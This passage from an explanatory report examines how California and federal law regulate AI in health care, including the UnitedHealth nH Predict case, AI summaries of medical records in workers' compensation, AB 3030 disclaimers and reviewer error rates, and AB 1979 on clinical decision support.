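In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reported that many of them would have required the court to evaluate federal Medicare standards, and that the Medicare Act overrides state law on the subjects those standards cover. The claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith survived because they depend on UnitedHealthcare's own documents. Those documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions and, according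 to the plaintiffs, did not mention AI.

UnitedHealth then tried to limit the evidence it had to disclose by asking the court to decide first whether nH Predict had replaced the company's physicians. The court refused in September 2025 (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth must disclose records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

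In summer 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defense, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defenses had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). As of September, the court had not certified a class or decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth's services, faces a similar lawsuit.

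Contract claims of this kind protect members only if the insurer's documents promise human review, and an insurer can rewrite its documents to say that software might decide claims. It cannot avoid a statute such as section 1367.01 that way, but for Medicare Advantage members the equivalent protection has to come from federal law.

### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, adopted a rule in April 2023 that applied to coverage from January 1, 2024. Under section 422.101 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a Medicare Advantage plan must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Section 422.566 requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review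 a denial of coverage based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

In February 2024, CMS sent plans guidance on how the rule applies to algorithms and AI. Plans may use these tools to help make decisions but remain responsible for following the rule. One of the agency's examples, which closely resembles nH Predict, is software that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A plan may use the forecast but may not end coverage based on it alone. The plan must reassess the patient's condition before giving notice that coverage will end.

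This is more precise than anything in SB 1120 because it specifies a step the plan must take and when. It came too late for Lokken, whose coverage ended in 2022.

CMS proposed a further provision on AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024 but left it out of the April 2025 final rule. The requirement to consider individual circumstances remained in place. CMS revises its Medicare Advantage rules every year, so anyone relying on the requirement should check the current text of section 422.101.

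### A signature as evidence of review

A regulator who checked only whether a doctor had signed each of Cigna's refusals would have found nothing wrong. The evidence was in monthly scorecards that recorded how many PxDx cases each medical director had cleared. Patients see only the refusal letter. Journalists obtained the scorecards from inside the company, and the plaintiffs had to sue to get more records.

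Reading times would be less useful in the UnitedHealth case, because a reviewer could spend an hour on a file and still feel unable to depart from the forecast. To find out whether the reviewer was free to disagree, a court would need the company's targets, its disciplinary records and the number of times staff overrode the forecast.

Neither lawsuit has established how many refusals were wrong. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx simply let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. A refusal that a doctor signs in a second can still be correct. A more careful review can also reach the wrong answer. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without the test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test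 medically necessary.

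## Summaries of medical records in California workers' compensation cases

Workers' compensation pays for medical care and lost earnings after an injury at work. In disputed claims, California regulates the reading of medical records more tightly than SB 1120 does for health insurers. Labor Code section 4628 makes the physician who signs a medical-legal report responsible for reviewing and summarizing the worker's records. Vendors now sell programs that summarize in minutes what a physician would need days to read. Section 4628 does not mention software, and how it applies to these programs is unsettled.

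### The evaluator and the file

If a worker and the employer's insurer disagree about a medical question, a qualified medical evaluator (QME) usually examines the worker. *Qualified Medical Evaluators and the Medical-Legal Process in California Workers' Compensation* (Heins, Mahler and colleagues, 2026) describes QMEs as physicians certified by the state's Division of Workers' Compensation to assess injured workers and write reports. The division offers three randomly selected names. A worker without a lawyer picks one, and if the worker has a lawyer, each side strikes one.

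*Increased Medical-Legal Costs and Current QME Supply* (David, Bullis and Widener-Brightwell, 2024) reports that roughly one claim in seven from 2015 to 2020 led to at least one medical-legal service. In these services, a medical evaluator gives an opinion on whether work caused the injury, how much permanent impairment remains, how much of the disability has other causes and what care the worker will need. A judge makes the final decision but needs medical evidence to do so.

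One page of a medical record can affect an injured worker's benefits. Suppose a warehouse worker hurts her back, and page 612 of her 1,000-page file mentions treatment for back pain ten years earlier. That note may lead an evaluator to attribute part of her disability to the older problem, which can reduce her benefits. An evaluator who misses the note may attribute all of the disability to the accident.

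### Three dollars a page

The California Department of Industrial Relations sets a flat fee of $2,015 for a comprehensive evaluation, which includes reviewing 200 pages of records. Each additional page adds $3.00. That rate has applied since April 2021 and was still in the fee schedule in August 2026.

For the warehouse worker's file, the evaluator would earn $2,015 plus $2,400 for the other 800 pages, or $4,415 in total. Reading those 800 pages at one minute each would take more than 13 hours and pay $180 an hour. Before 2021, evaluators earned $250 an hour for supplemental reports, so a physician who wants to match the old rate has to read a page every 43 seconds. If the physician instead spends two hours checking a summary that software wrote, the same $2,400 comes to $1,200 an hour.

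The fee therefore rewards fast reading. Evaluators have less influence over the number of pages, because the parties send the records and must declare how many there are. The fee schedule contains one safeguard, which requires the physician to verify the total number of pages reviewed under penalty of perjury. A physician who billed for 1,000 pages after reading only a ten-page summary would risk making a false statement under oath.

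David and colleagues studied payments under the new schedule for the California Workers' Compensation Institute, an industry research group. Extra pages added to the bill in 43.3% of comprehensive evaluations. In those cases, the median was 259 extra pages, which added $777, and the average was 606 pages, which added $1,817. The largest file had 21,600 extra pages, which added $64,800. At a minute each, those pages would have taken 360 hours to read, or nine 40-hour weeks.

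The average payment for a comprehensive evaluation rose by 52%, from $2,065 to $3,139, although the division had aimed for a 25% increase in reimbursement. The per-page fee accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise. Under the old schedule, evaluators and insurers argued over how complex a case was, which is harder to measure than the number of pages.

The fee does not rise automatically with inflation. A cost-of-living adjustment was the most frequent request in focus groups of current and former evaluators, according to *Access to Care and Medical Delivery in California Workers' Compensation* (Dworsky, 2026), a presentation of RAND Corporation research. Each year without an adjustment gives evaluators more reason to save time on reading.

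### What section 4628 requires

Section 4628 predates generative AI by decades, and the appeals board was already applying it in the 1990s. Lawyers call it the anti-ghostwriting statute, because it aims to stop physicians from signing reports that other people wrote. Robert Rassp, the presiding workers' compensation judge in Los Angeles, reproduces the full text in an article that gives his personal views, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Medicine and Law* (2025). The section divides the work as follows:

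| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Examining the worker | The signing physician, though a nurse may do routine tasks such as taking blood pressure |
| Taking a complete history | The signing physician, though someone else may prepare the initial outline |
| Reviewing and summarizing earlier medical records | The signing physician, though someone else may excerpt them |
| Composing and drafting the conclusions | The signing physician only |
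| Clerical work | Anyone |

A physician who accepts help with the history or the records must review the excerpts and the entire outline. The physician must also make any further inquiries and examinations needed to identify the medical issues.

On its own, that duty covers only the excerpts, not the records they come from. But the section also lists "reviewing" prior records among the physician's own tasks. The *California Medical-Legal Quality Assurance Checklist* (Feinberg and Richardson, 2025), which the division publishes, takes the stricter view that an evaluator must review all the records received and can't rely on a summary from one of the parties or from an earlier evaluator. The same reasoning would apply to a software-generated summary.

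The report must give the name and qualifications of everyone who did non-clerical work for it. It must also state when and where the evaluation took place and confirm that the signing physician performed it.

The physician then signs a declaration under penalty of perjury that the contents are true to the best of the physician's knowledge and belief. For information from others, the physician declares that the report describes it accurately and that, unless the report notes otherwise, the physician believes it. A physician who has not compared a summary with the records has little basis for that statement.

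Any failure to comply makes the report inadmissible and removes the duty to pay for it. If the physician knowingly failed to comply, a judge or the appeals board can also impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and hold the physician in contempt. A physician who receives a civil penalty may be put on probation or lose QME certification, temporarily or permanently. For the warehouse worker's file, the physician would lose a fee of $4,415, which is more than the maximum civil penalty for a single violation.

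### Whether software counts as a person

Under Section 4628, "no person" other than the physician may take part in the nonclerical preparation of the report. A physician could argue that a program is not a person, so the ban does not cover it and the report does not have to name it. Health insurers could have made a similar argument about the word "individual" before SB 1120.

Even if software falls outside the ban, the physician still has to review its excerpts. The duty to review applies whenever the excerpting "is not done by the physician", whether or not a person did it.

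A judge could also read the section more strictly, as allowing a physician to use software to find and copy relevant passages but not to write the summary. The section lets others excerpt records but reserves summarizing for the physician. Excerpting normally means copying passages, whereas a language model writes new sentences about them.

The closest precedent, the 1998 case *City of Los Angeles v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board (Webster)*, concerns a much simpler program. A physician's report included software-generated scores and interpretations of a personality test without identifying their source. The report remained valid because the physician later disclosed the source and had based the conclusions on a personal evaluation. *Webster* suggests that a physician must disclose the use of software but can correct an omission later. It offers weaker support for using AI to summarize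 records, because section 4628 expressly reserves summarizing for the physician and does not mention scoring tests.

Rassp asks whether section 4628 prohibits generative AI in these reports, and says regulations and case law may be needed to answer the question. He wants physicians to disclose in writing any use of AI, partly because a lawyer can't cross-examine a computer program. He cites vendors' claims that their software accurately summarizes 500 pages in seven minutes, and calls for studies comparing its summaries with those by human evaluators. He knew of no such studies when he updated the article in January 2025.

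Rassp also asks who should receive the $3 per page when software has read the records. Section 4628 limits charges to the physician's own professional services and certain reasonable costs, such as tests and clerical work. An insurer could argue that reading done only by a program is not part of the physician's services.

### Human summarizers before the appeals board

The Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, which reviews trial judges' decisions, has ruled on several reports in which people other than the physician summarized the records. Three-member panels made the decisions below, which other panels and judges may cite but do not have to follow.

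In *Sonnier v. Los Angeles Unified School District* (2021), the evaluator admitted under oath in a deposition that he had not prepared the summaries in his reports. Unknown people had written them. The panel found the reports inadmissible and called section 4628 "a strict liability statute", meaning that it would not consider whether the violation had made the reports less reliable. Under that rule, the accuracy of an AI summary would not matter if the physician had violated the section in obtaining it.

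Donald Lee, the evaluator in the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board's *Annette McDonnell vs. Paradise Ridge Winery* (2024), also had help with his summary of the records, but he could describe how he checked it. He testified that he compared the summary with the original records side by side on a split screen and corrected it himself. When a lawyer asked whether he had reviewed 1,000 pages that way, he said he had. He could not at first recall his assistants' names, but he listed them in a later report. The panel agreed with the trial judge that the evidence did not establish a violation.

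The panel treated the assistants' work as excerpting, even though the trial judge called some of them "summarizers". Physicians who use AI could argue for the same flexibility if they check the output as closely as Lee said he did.

#### Gurrola Martinez

Manuel Gurrola Martinez injured his right arm and shoulder in March 2022 while working for a wallboard company. Lorenzo Hughes, the qualified medical evaluator (QME), wrote six reports on the case. After his deposition in February 2025, the insurer's claims administrator asked for a new evaluator on the ground that Hughes had let an outside firm, Doctus, summarize the medical records.

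The trial judge agreed in May 2025, finding that Hughes had violated section 4628, that the reports must be struck from the record and that the parties should choose a new evaluator. Gurrola Martinez challenged the decision, partly because a new evaluation would delay his case.

In *Manuel Gurrola Martinez vs. H & H Wallboard, Inc* (August 25, 2025), a panel of the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board thought it "very likely" that the trial judge was right about the violation. But it rescinded the judge's decision because nobody had told Hughes that his six reports were at risk or given him a chance to respond, and he stood to lose payment for all of them. The panel returned the case to the judge with instructions to notify Hughes of the specific defects and hear his response.

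The decision therefore did not finally determine that Hughes broke the law. It also does not mention AI, and it describes Doctus only as a third party that summarized records. *Disclosure Requirements for QME Reports in California* (Knecht, 2025), an article on the website of the software vendor MediScan AI, presents the case as guidance for physicians who use AI, which is a reasonable comparison but not one the panel made.

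The panel also listed defects that physicians had been able to correct, including a missing declaration under penalty of perjury and a missing summary of the records. But physicians could not correct reports that relied on X-rays taken by an unlicensed technician, or the reports in *Sonnier*. A physician who read the whole file but forgot to name an AI program might be able to add the name later, as in *Webster*, while one who read only the program's summary would have a much weaker case for correcting the report.

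#### Birdsong

Kiesha Birdsong, a customer service and billing representative, claimed that her job had injured her hands, back and other parts of her body. Her employer denied the claim. The qualified medical evaluator (QME), Donald Kim, listed several people who had helped with his reports but did not explain what each had done.

At his deposition, Kim said somebody had provided a summary and he had then checked both it and the actual reports, so the material was "reviewed twice". The trial judge found no ghostwriting but declined to admit Kim's reports for the time being because they did not describe the helpers' roles in detail. Without Kim's reports, there was too little medical evidence to decide whether work had caused the injuries. The judge sent the case back to Kim for a supplemental report.

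In *Kiesha Birdsong vs. TalentBurst, Inc*, dated April 27, 2026, a Workers' Compensation Appeals Board panel rejected the employer's arguments that section 4628 ruled out going back to Kim and that Birdsong should receive nothing. It accepted the trial judge's reliance on Kim's testimony that he had personally reviewed the records. It also advised parties in future cases to raise an alleged violation as a specific issue for trial and to notify the evaluator.

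Kim's and Lee's own accounts were the main evidence that they had read the records. Neither decision mentions a log of how long a file was open. Testimony under oath is still better evidence than a signature alone, because the opposing lawyer can ask how the physician worked and what happened when the summary was wrong.

A physician who checks each statement in the summary against the records will catch false statements, but will miss the note on page 612 if the summary never mentions it. To find omissions, the physician has to read through the records, which is the slow work the per-page fee is meant to cover.

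Employers or their insurers brought the challenges in *McDonnell*, *Gurrola Martinez* and *Birdsong*. The defendant in *McDonnell* had already tried and failed to replace Lee for alleged bias. Employers and insurers may use section 4628 to remove an evaluator whose opinion they dislike, and the injured worker then has to wait for another examination.

### The state's advice on disclosing AI

The California Division of Workers' Compensation announced its checklist for medical-legal reports on July 31, 2024. The announcement, *Division of Workers' Compensation Posts California Medical-Legal Quality Assurance Checklist* (2024), does not mention AI. In it, the Division describes the checklist as a tool for physicians and cautions them not to treat it as a required format or as legal advice.

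In the 2025 version of the checklist, Feinberg and Richardson, a physician and a lawyer on the division's staff, recommend that physicians who use AI give at least the program's name and its purpose. They also tell physicians to ask their licensing board about disclosure. This advice appears in the part of the checklist about people who assisted with the report, next to the instruction to name anyone who summarized records.

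The paper does not say that section 4628 permits AI summaries. If a physician's report states that the records were summarized with a named program, that does not show that anyone read them, and it might even prompt the other side to ask what the physician did personally.

According to Knecht, whose article has changed since it was first published, an October 2026 update of the checklist recommends that physicians also certify that they have verified the report's statements and conclusions. Knecht describes this as the authors' suggestion, not an official ruling on whether the technology is lawful.

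### Developments in 2026

No California bill, regulation or Workers' Compensation Appeals Board decision from 2026 appears to deal specifically with AI summaries of medical records. The board did address AI in legal documents that year in *Gilberto Lopez Mendoza*, concluding that people may use AI to help prepare petitions and other filings. However, a filing that misrepresents the facts or the law is initial evidence of conduct the board can punish, whether or not AI was involved. This reasoning makes whoever files the document responsible for it, much as section 4628 makes the physician who signs the report responsible. It does not settle whether a physician may delegate the summary to software, because section 4628 restricts how physicians prepare their reports as well as what the reports contain.

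The California Division of Workers' Compensation could have addressed the question when it proposed changes to the rules for evaluators in May 2026. Its notice, *DWC posts proposed amendments to the qualified medical evaluator regulations* (2026), invited public comments on the draft. The draft, *Proposed Qualified Medical Provider (QME) Process Regulations* (2026), does not mention AI in its provisions on evaluators' eligibility, training and appointments. New evaluators must take at least 16 hours of instruction in report writing, which covers the review of records, but the draft adds nothing about checking a summary that software wrote.

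A standard report form could make disclosure more routine. California Labor Code § 4062.4 (2025) requires the division's administrative director to develop a template for QME reports that includes all the legal requirements. The template could include questions about whether the physician used AI, for what purpose, and whether the physician read the original records. Using the template would still not prove that a report complied with the law.

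## AI-drafted messages to patients: California's AB 3030

Many patients send their doctors questions through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to the clinic's medical records. AI now drafts some of the replies. More than 100 health systems use it to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. AB 3030 requires California clinics to tell the patient that AI wrote such a reply unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

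### Providers, messages and disclaimers

Assemblymember Lisa Calderon wrote AB 3030, which took effect on January 1, 2025, as section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code. It applies to clinics, solo and group physician practices, and health facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes. It does not name health insurers or companies that sell health apps.

The duty applies when one of these providers uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's health status. Messages about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters are exempt. An appointment reminder that also tells the patient to stop taking a blood thinner beforehand probably needs a disclaimer.

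The California Legislature set a separate disclaimer rule for each medium:

| Medium | Where the disclaimer must appear |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning of each message |
| Online chat and other continuous exchanges | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

The message must also clearly explain how to contact a human health care provider, an employee or another "appropriate person". An earlier draft required a way to reach a health care provider, but under the final wording, a patient worried about a dose might reach a receptionist first.

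### What counts as "read and reviewed"

If a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message, the clinic can leave out the disclaimer and the contact instructions. The reviewer can be a physician, nurse, pharmacist or physical therapist. SB 1120 requires an insurer's reviewer to be competent in the clinical issues, but AB 3030 has no such requirement, nor does it require the reviewer to know the patient.

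Summaries of the law differ on the exemption. Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024), in *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, say it covers messages that a provider has "reviewed and approved". LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75* adds that the review must happen before the clinic shares the message. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) omits the exemption from its summary.

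The statute does not specify when the review must happen, but a message without a disclaimer is lawful only if someone reviewed it before it was sent. The statute also does not mention approval, so a nurse who read a draft, had doubts and sent it anyway would arguably comply.

The statute also doesn't require anyone to document the review. A clinic that relies on the exemption may still need evidence of it, and its records system may hold some. For a study of errors in AI drafts, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues extracted 246,588 message threads from Stanford Health Care in California, including the AI's drafts, the clinicians' final replies and timestamps (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025). Records like these show whether a clinician changed the draft, but if the clinician changed nothing, they can't show whether the clinician read it.

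The exemption for human-reviewed messages is of little use for live conversations. A chatbot replies within seconds, so nobody has time to review the answer before the patient sees it, and the clinic has to display the disclaimer.

### The disclosure that legislators dropped

For part of 2024, the bill required disclosure even on messages that a human had reviewed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), prepared for an April hearing, proposed that a reviewed message state that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. The committee wanted patients to treat AI-written instructions with "an appropriate degree of skepticism". In the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), staff recommended in May that the board support this version, partly because it would make patients more aware of how they receive care.

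The June 27 amendment to *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) replaced the double disclosure with the exemption. According to Metnick and colleagues, several state medical associations supported the exemption because they feared that providers would otherwise miss out on the time AI could save. In August, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association took a neutral position on the amended bill. In their letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (Farouk and Soares, 2024), they acknowledged that patients want to know whether a message came from their doctor or from AI. Under the exemption, patients need not be told that a message was AI-generated if their doctor has reviewed it.

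Suppose patients at two clinics ask whether to take a double dose of a heart drug after missing one. The first clinic's software replies directly, so the message opens with a disclaimer and explains how to reach a person. At the second clinic, a nurse with forty messages waiting glances at the same AI text and sends it without a disclaimer. The second patient will probably assume that the nurse wrote it. If the advice is wrong, the first patient has more reason to question it, even though only the second clinic had a human look at the reply. Metnick and colleagues warn that clinicians' review could become a rubber stamp, and mention concerns that the exemption for reviewed messages could give patients a false sense of security.

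The argument for exempting reviewed messages is that a disclaimer does not correct a wrong dose. The Assembly committee imagined an AI assistant telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol. A disclaimer might make the patient hesitate, but a nurse who read the message first would stop it. AB 3030 does not require review, but the exemption gives clinics a reason to pay for it.

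The April version would have given patients the disclosure whether or not anyone reviewed the message, but clinics would have gained little from reviewing it. The exemption for reviewed messages is better for patients only if reviewers catch a good share of the errors.

### How many errors doctors catch

Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to check and edit. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

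- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor dealt with all four errors. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Some doctors therefore edited a faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that a doctor reviewed the draft carefully.

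Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggested automation complacency as a possible cause, since most of the drafts were sound.

The study was small, used fictitious patients, and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, some of whom might also have missed the ketoacidosis. Still, the doctors in the study knew their task was to review drafts, the task AB 3030 relies on, and they missed most of the errors.

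*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reported a more encouraging result. An AI system interviewed actors playing patients, then wrote a clinical note and a message to the patient for a primary care doctor to check. The overseeing doctors accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios, and were consistently able to correct statements the system had made up. The doctors had a full clinical note and could edit its assessment and treatment plan as well as the message. But a clinic can claim the AB 3030 exemption even if its reviewer has read only the message.

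Chen and colleagues had a physician check 100 of the Stanford drafts against the patients' records, and the physician found at least one error in 57. That overstates the usual rate, because the researchers deliberately included many drafts that an automated checker had flagged. Of the 57 faulty drafts, 54 had a problem in clinical reasoning and only 16 had one in clarity or tone, so a quick read for tone would miss most of these problems.

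The same study tested software as an extra check. When the software was given clinicians' replies to similar messages, its labels matched the physician's exactly for half of the drafts, compared with a third without them. It still missed about 42% of the individual errors that the physician identified.

### Edits and time saved

Clinics adopt AI drafts largely to save time, but careful review uses up some of the time saved. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in an experiment with nine eye surgeons in India. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft, or telling the AI what to change.

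Surgeons took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to handle a draft they could edit directly. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50.2 seconds each, so almost all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. They spent about 21 seconds on each of those, which is long enough to read a draft of roughly 60 words but leaves little time to look anything up.

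One surgeon admitted that he would have told a patient to wait two weeks before washing the hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Surgeons did correct other errors, including a draft that said surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, when they do.

The drafts nevertheless improved the answers overall. Surgeons who did not know how their colleagues had produced each answer rated the AI-assisted ones as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with seven of those for which surgeons could edit the AI draft directly. Answers written from scratch also averaged only about 90 characters, compared with 335, and some left out necessary warnings. Sharma and colleagues did not have the original drafts rated, so their results don't show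 how much of the improvement came from the surgeons' review.

Clinic staff usually ignore AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health care professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for the others, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out that saving.

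These results resemble those of an early Stanford pilot, published in 2024. Physician's Weekly reported that the pilot's 162 clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and spent no less time on replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low use in live pilots, inconsistent time savings and a near-universal need for edits. Clinicians who choose which drafts to use already do some reviewing, since they can throw out the bad ones, but the danger grows as drafts get good enough that clinicians stop doing so.

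Drafts from newer models still need editing. Researchers at Dartmouth compared drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

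Drafts are improving, though. In the *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Drafts from two systems run by the hospital scored higher than those from Epic, a major supplier of medical records software, and clinicians thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing. The systems differed more in completeness and empathy than in correctness. A reviewer may therefore find the newer drafts much more convincing when they are only somewhat more accurate. The study concluded that a human still needs to review replies before patients receive them.

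### How patients react to a disclaimer

Clinics may prefer review if they expect a disclaimer to put patients off. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, measured that effect at Duke University's health system in late 2023. They sent members of a patient advisory committee made-up exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer, and 1,455 people responded. The researchers randomly varied whether AI or a doctor had written the reply and, separately, whether it was labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a doctor or left unlabeled, so some of the labels were false.

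Respondents preferred the AI's text by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But they rated messages labelled as AI 0.13 points lower than those attributed to a doctor and 0.09 points lower than those with no label. Some 78% of respondents were satisfied with messages labelled as AI, compared with 81% for unlabelled messages and 82% for those attributed to a doctor.

Telling patients that AI wrote a message therefore lowered their satisfaction only slightly, which weakens the case for dropping the double disclosure. Satisfaction hardly differed between unlabelled messages and those attributed to a doctor, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, patients who receive a reviewed AI message under AB 3030 will tend to believe that their clinician wrote it.

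The respondents were mostly well-educated volunteers who judged a 2023 model's replies to questions they had not asked. Patients may have since grown more used to AI, or more wary of it.

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five possible disclosures. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". A California clinic probably could not use that sentence on an unreviewed message, because the disclaimer must indicate that generative AI produced the communication. The clinic could voluntarily add a similar sentence to a reviewed message, if it was true.

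### Enforcement

The legislature changed the bill's sanctions several times. An early version protected providers from licensing discipline for leaving out the disclaimer. The Assembly committee removed that protection, arguing that it would encourage clinics to adopt AI at the expense of patients' safety. A later draft made violations a crime, but the June amendment removed the criminal penalty.

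The final law leaves enforcement to the agencies that already license facilities, clinics and physicians. It lists no specific penalties (Duane Morris, *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI*, 2024) and does not expressly allow patients to sue.

The Medical Board of California predicted in August 2024 that enforcement would probably cost it little and would arise from complaints about physicians. The board's *Legislative Analysis* (May 2026) describes AB 3030 but mentions no enforcement cases. Its main subject is AB 1979, a later bill on AI in clinical decisions, so the omission is only weak evidence that there have been none.

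Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this law. If a clinic sends an AI message without human review or a disclaimer, the patient sees an ordinary reply. The patient would need a reason to suspect that AI was involved, and an investigator would then need the clinic's internal records to establish the violation.

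## AI advice in patient care: California's AB 1979 and two vetoed bills

AI also advises clinicians on how to treat patients. Hospital software might warn that a patient is deteriorating, suggest a diagnosis from a scan or recommend sending someone home. The California Assembly's analysis for legislators, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), includes survey data showing that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and 79% of those hospitals used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. AB 1979 requires California hospitals and clinics to let licensed professionals disagree with such advice.

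Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, and vetoed two related bills the same day. AB 2575 would have protected health care workers who override AI advice, and SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to approve many uses of AI in mental health care. AB 1979 and SB 503, a law on bias in the same tools, both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

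### What AB 1979 requires

Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote AB 1979, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices, but not to insurers or the companies that develop AI tools.

AB 1979 defines a clinical decision support system as an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excludes software for booking appointments, taking payments and educating patients, as long as the task does not require a professional license. California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, so a fixed rule that warns whenever a doctor prescribes two particular drugs together might fall outside the law. AB 1979 is narrower in this respect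 than SB 1120.

When such a system informs a patient's care, the hospital or clinic must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Suppose the software rates a patient recovering from surgery as low risk and recommends discharge, but a nurse finds the patient confused and short of breath. The hospital must let the nurse act on that observation, for example by calling a physician. The statute does not list specific steps, but training and an easy way to record disagreement would presumably count. A hospital that made nurses get a manager's permission for every override, and rarely gave it, would have trouble defending that practice.

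This duty protects the nurse's ability to exercise judgment without requiring the nurse to use it. The hospital may still have complied if the nurse was free to examine the patient but accepted the recommendation without doing so. AB 1979 does not expressly require anyone to review the software's advice, although it has a reputation as a human-oversight law.

AB 1979's two prohibitions are firmer. A hospital or clinic may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. Without the second prohibition, a clinic could have a medical assistant carry out a nurse's assessment by following AI instructions for each step on a tablet.

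The Assembly's analysis uses the company Hippocratic AI as an example of where the line may be hard to draw. Its voice agents prepare patients for appointments and follow up after procedures, tasks that nurses or medical assistants often perform but that may not require a license. An agent that reads out a surgeon's instructions would probably be lawful under AB 1979, but one that decides whether a patient who mentions chest pain should go to an emergency room is probably doing a nurse's job.

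AB 1979's ban on AI acting independently adds little in medicine. According to the Medical Board of California, only a licensed human may practice medicine in the state, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients. AB 1979 extends this principle to other licensed professions and puts the duty on the organization that deploys the AI. But the law does not define "independently". A clinic could argue that AI does not act independently as long as a professional approves its decisions, even a hundred at a time, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with refusals.

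The law also brings health care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality act. It exempts automated documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders.

### How the text changed

Earlier versions of AB 1979 demanded more of hospitals and clinics:

| Version in 2026 | Main rule for hospitals and clinics |
|---|---|
| March 19 | Do not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
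| April 9 | Do not use AI for tasks that replace professional judgment |
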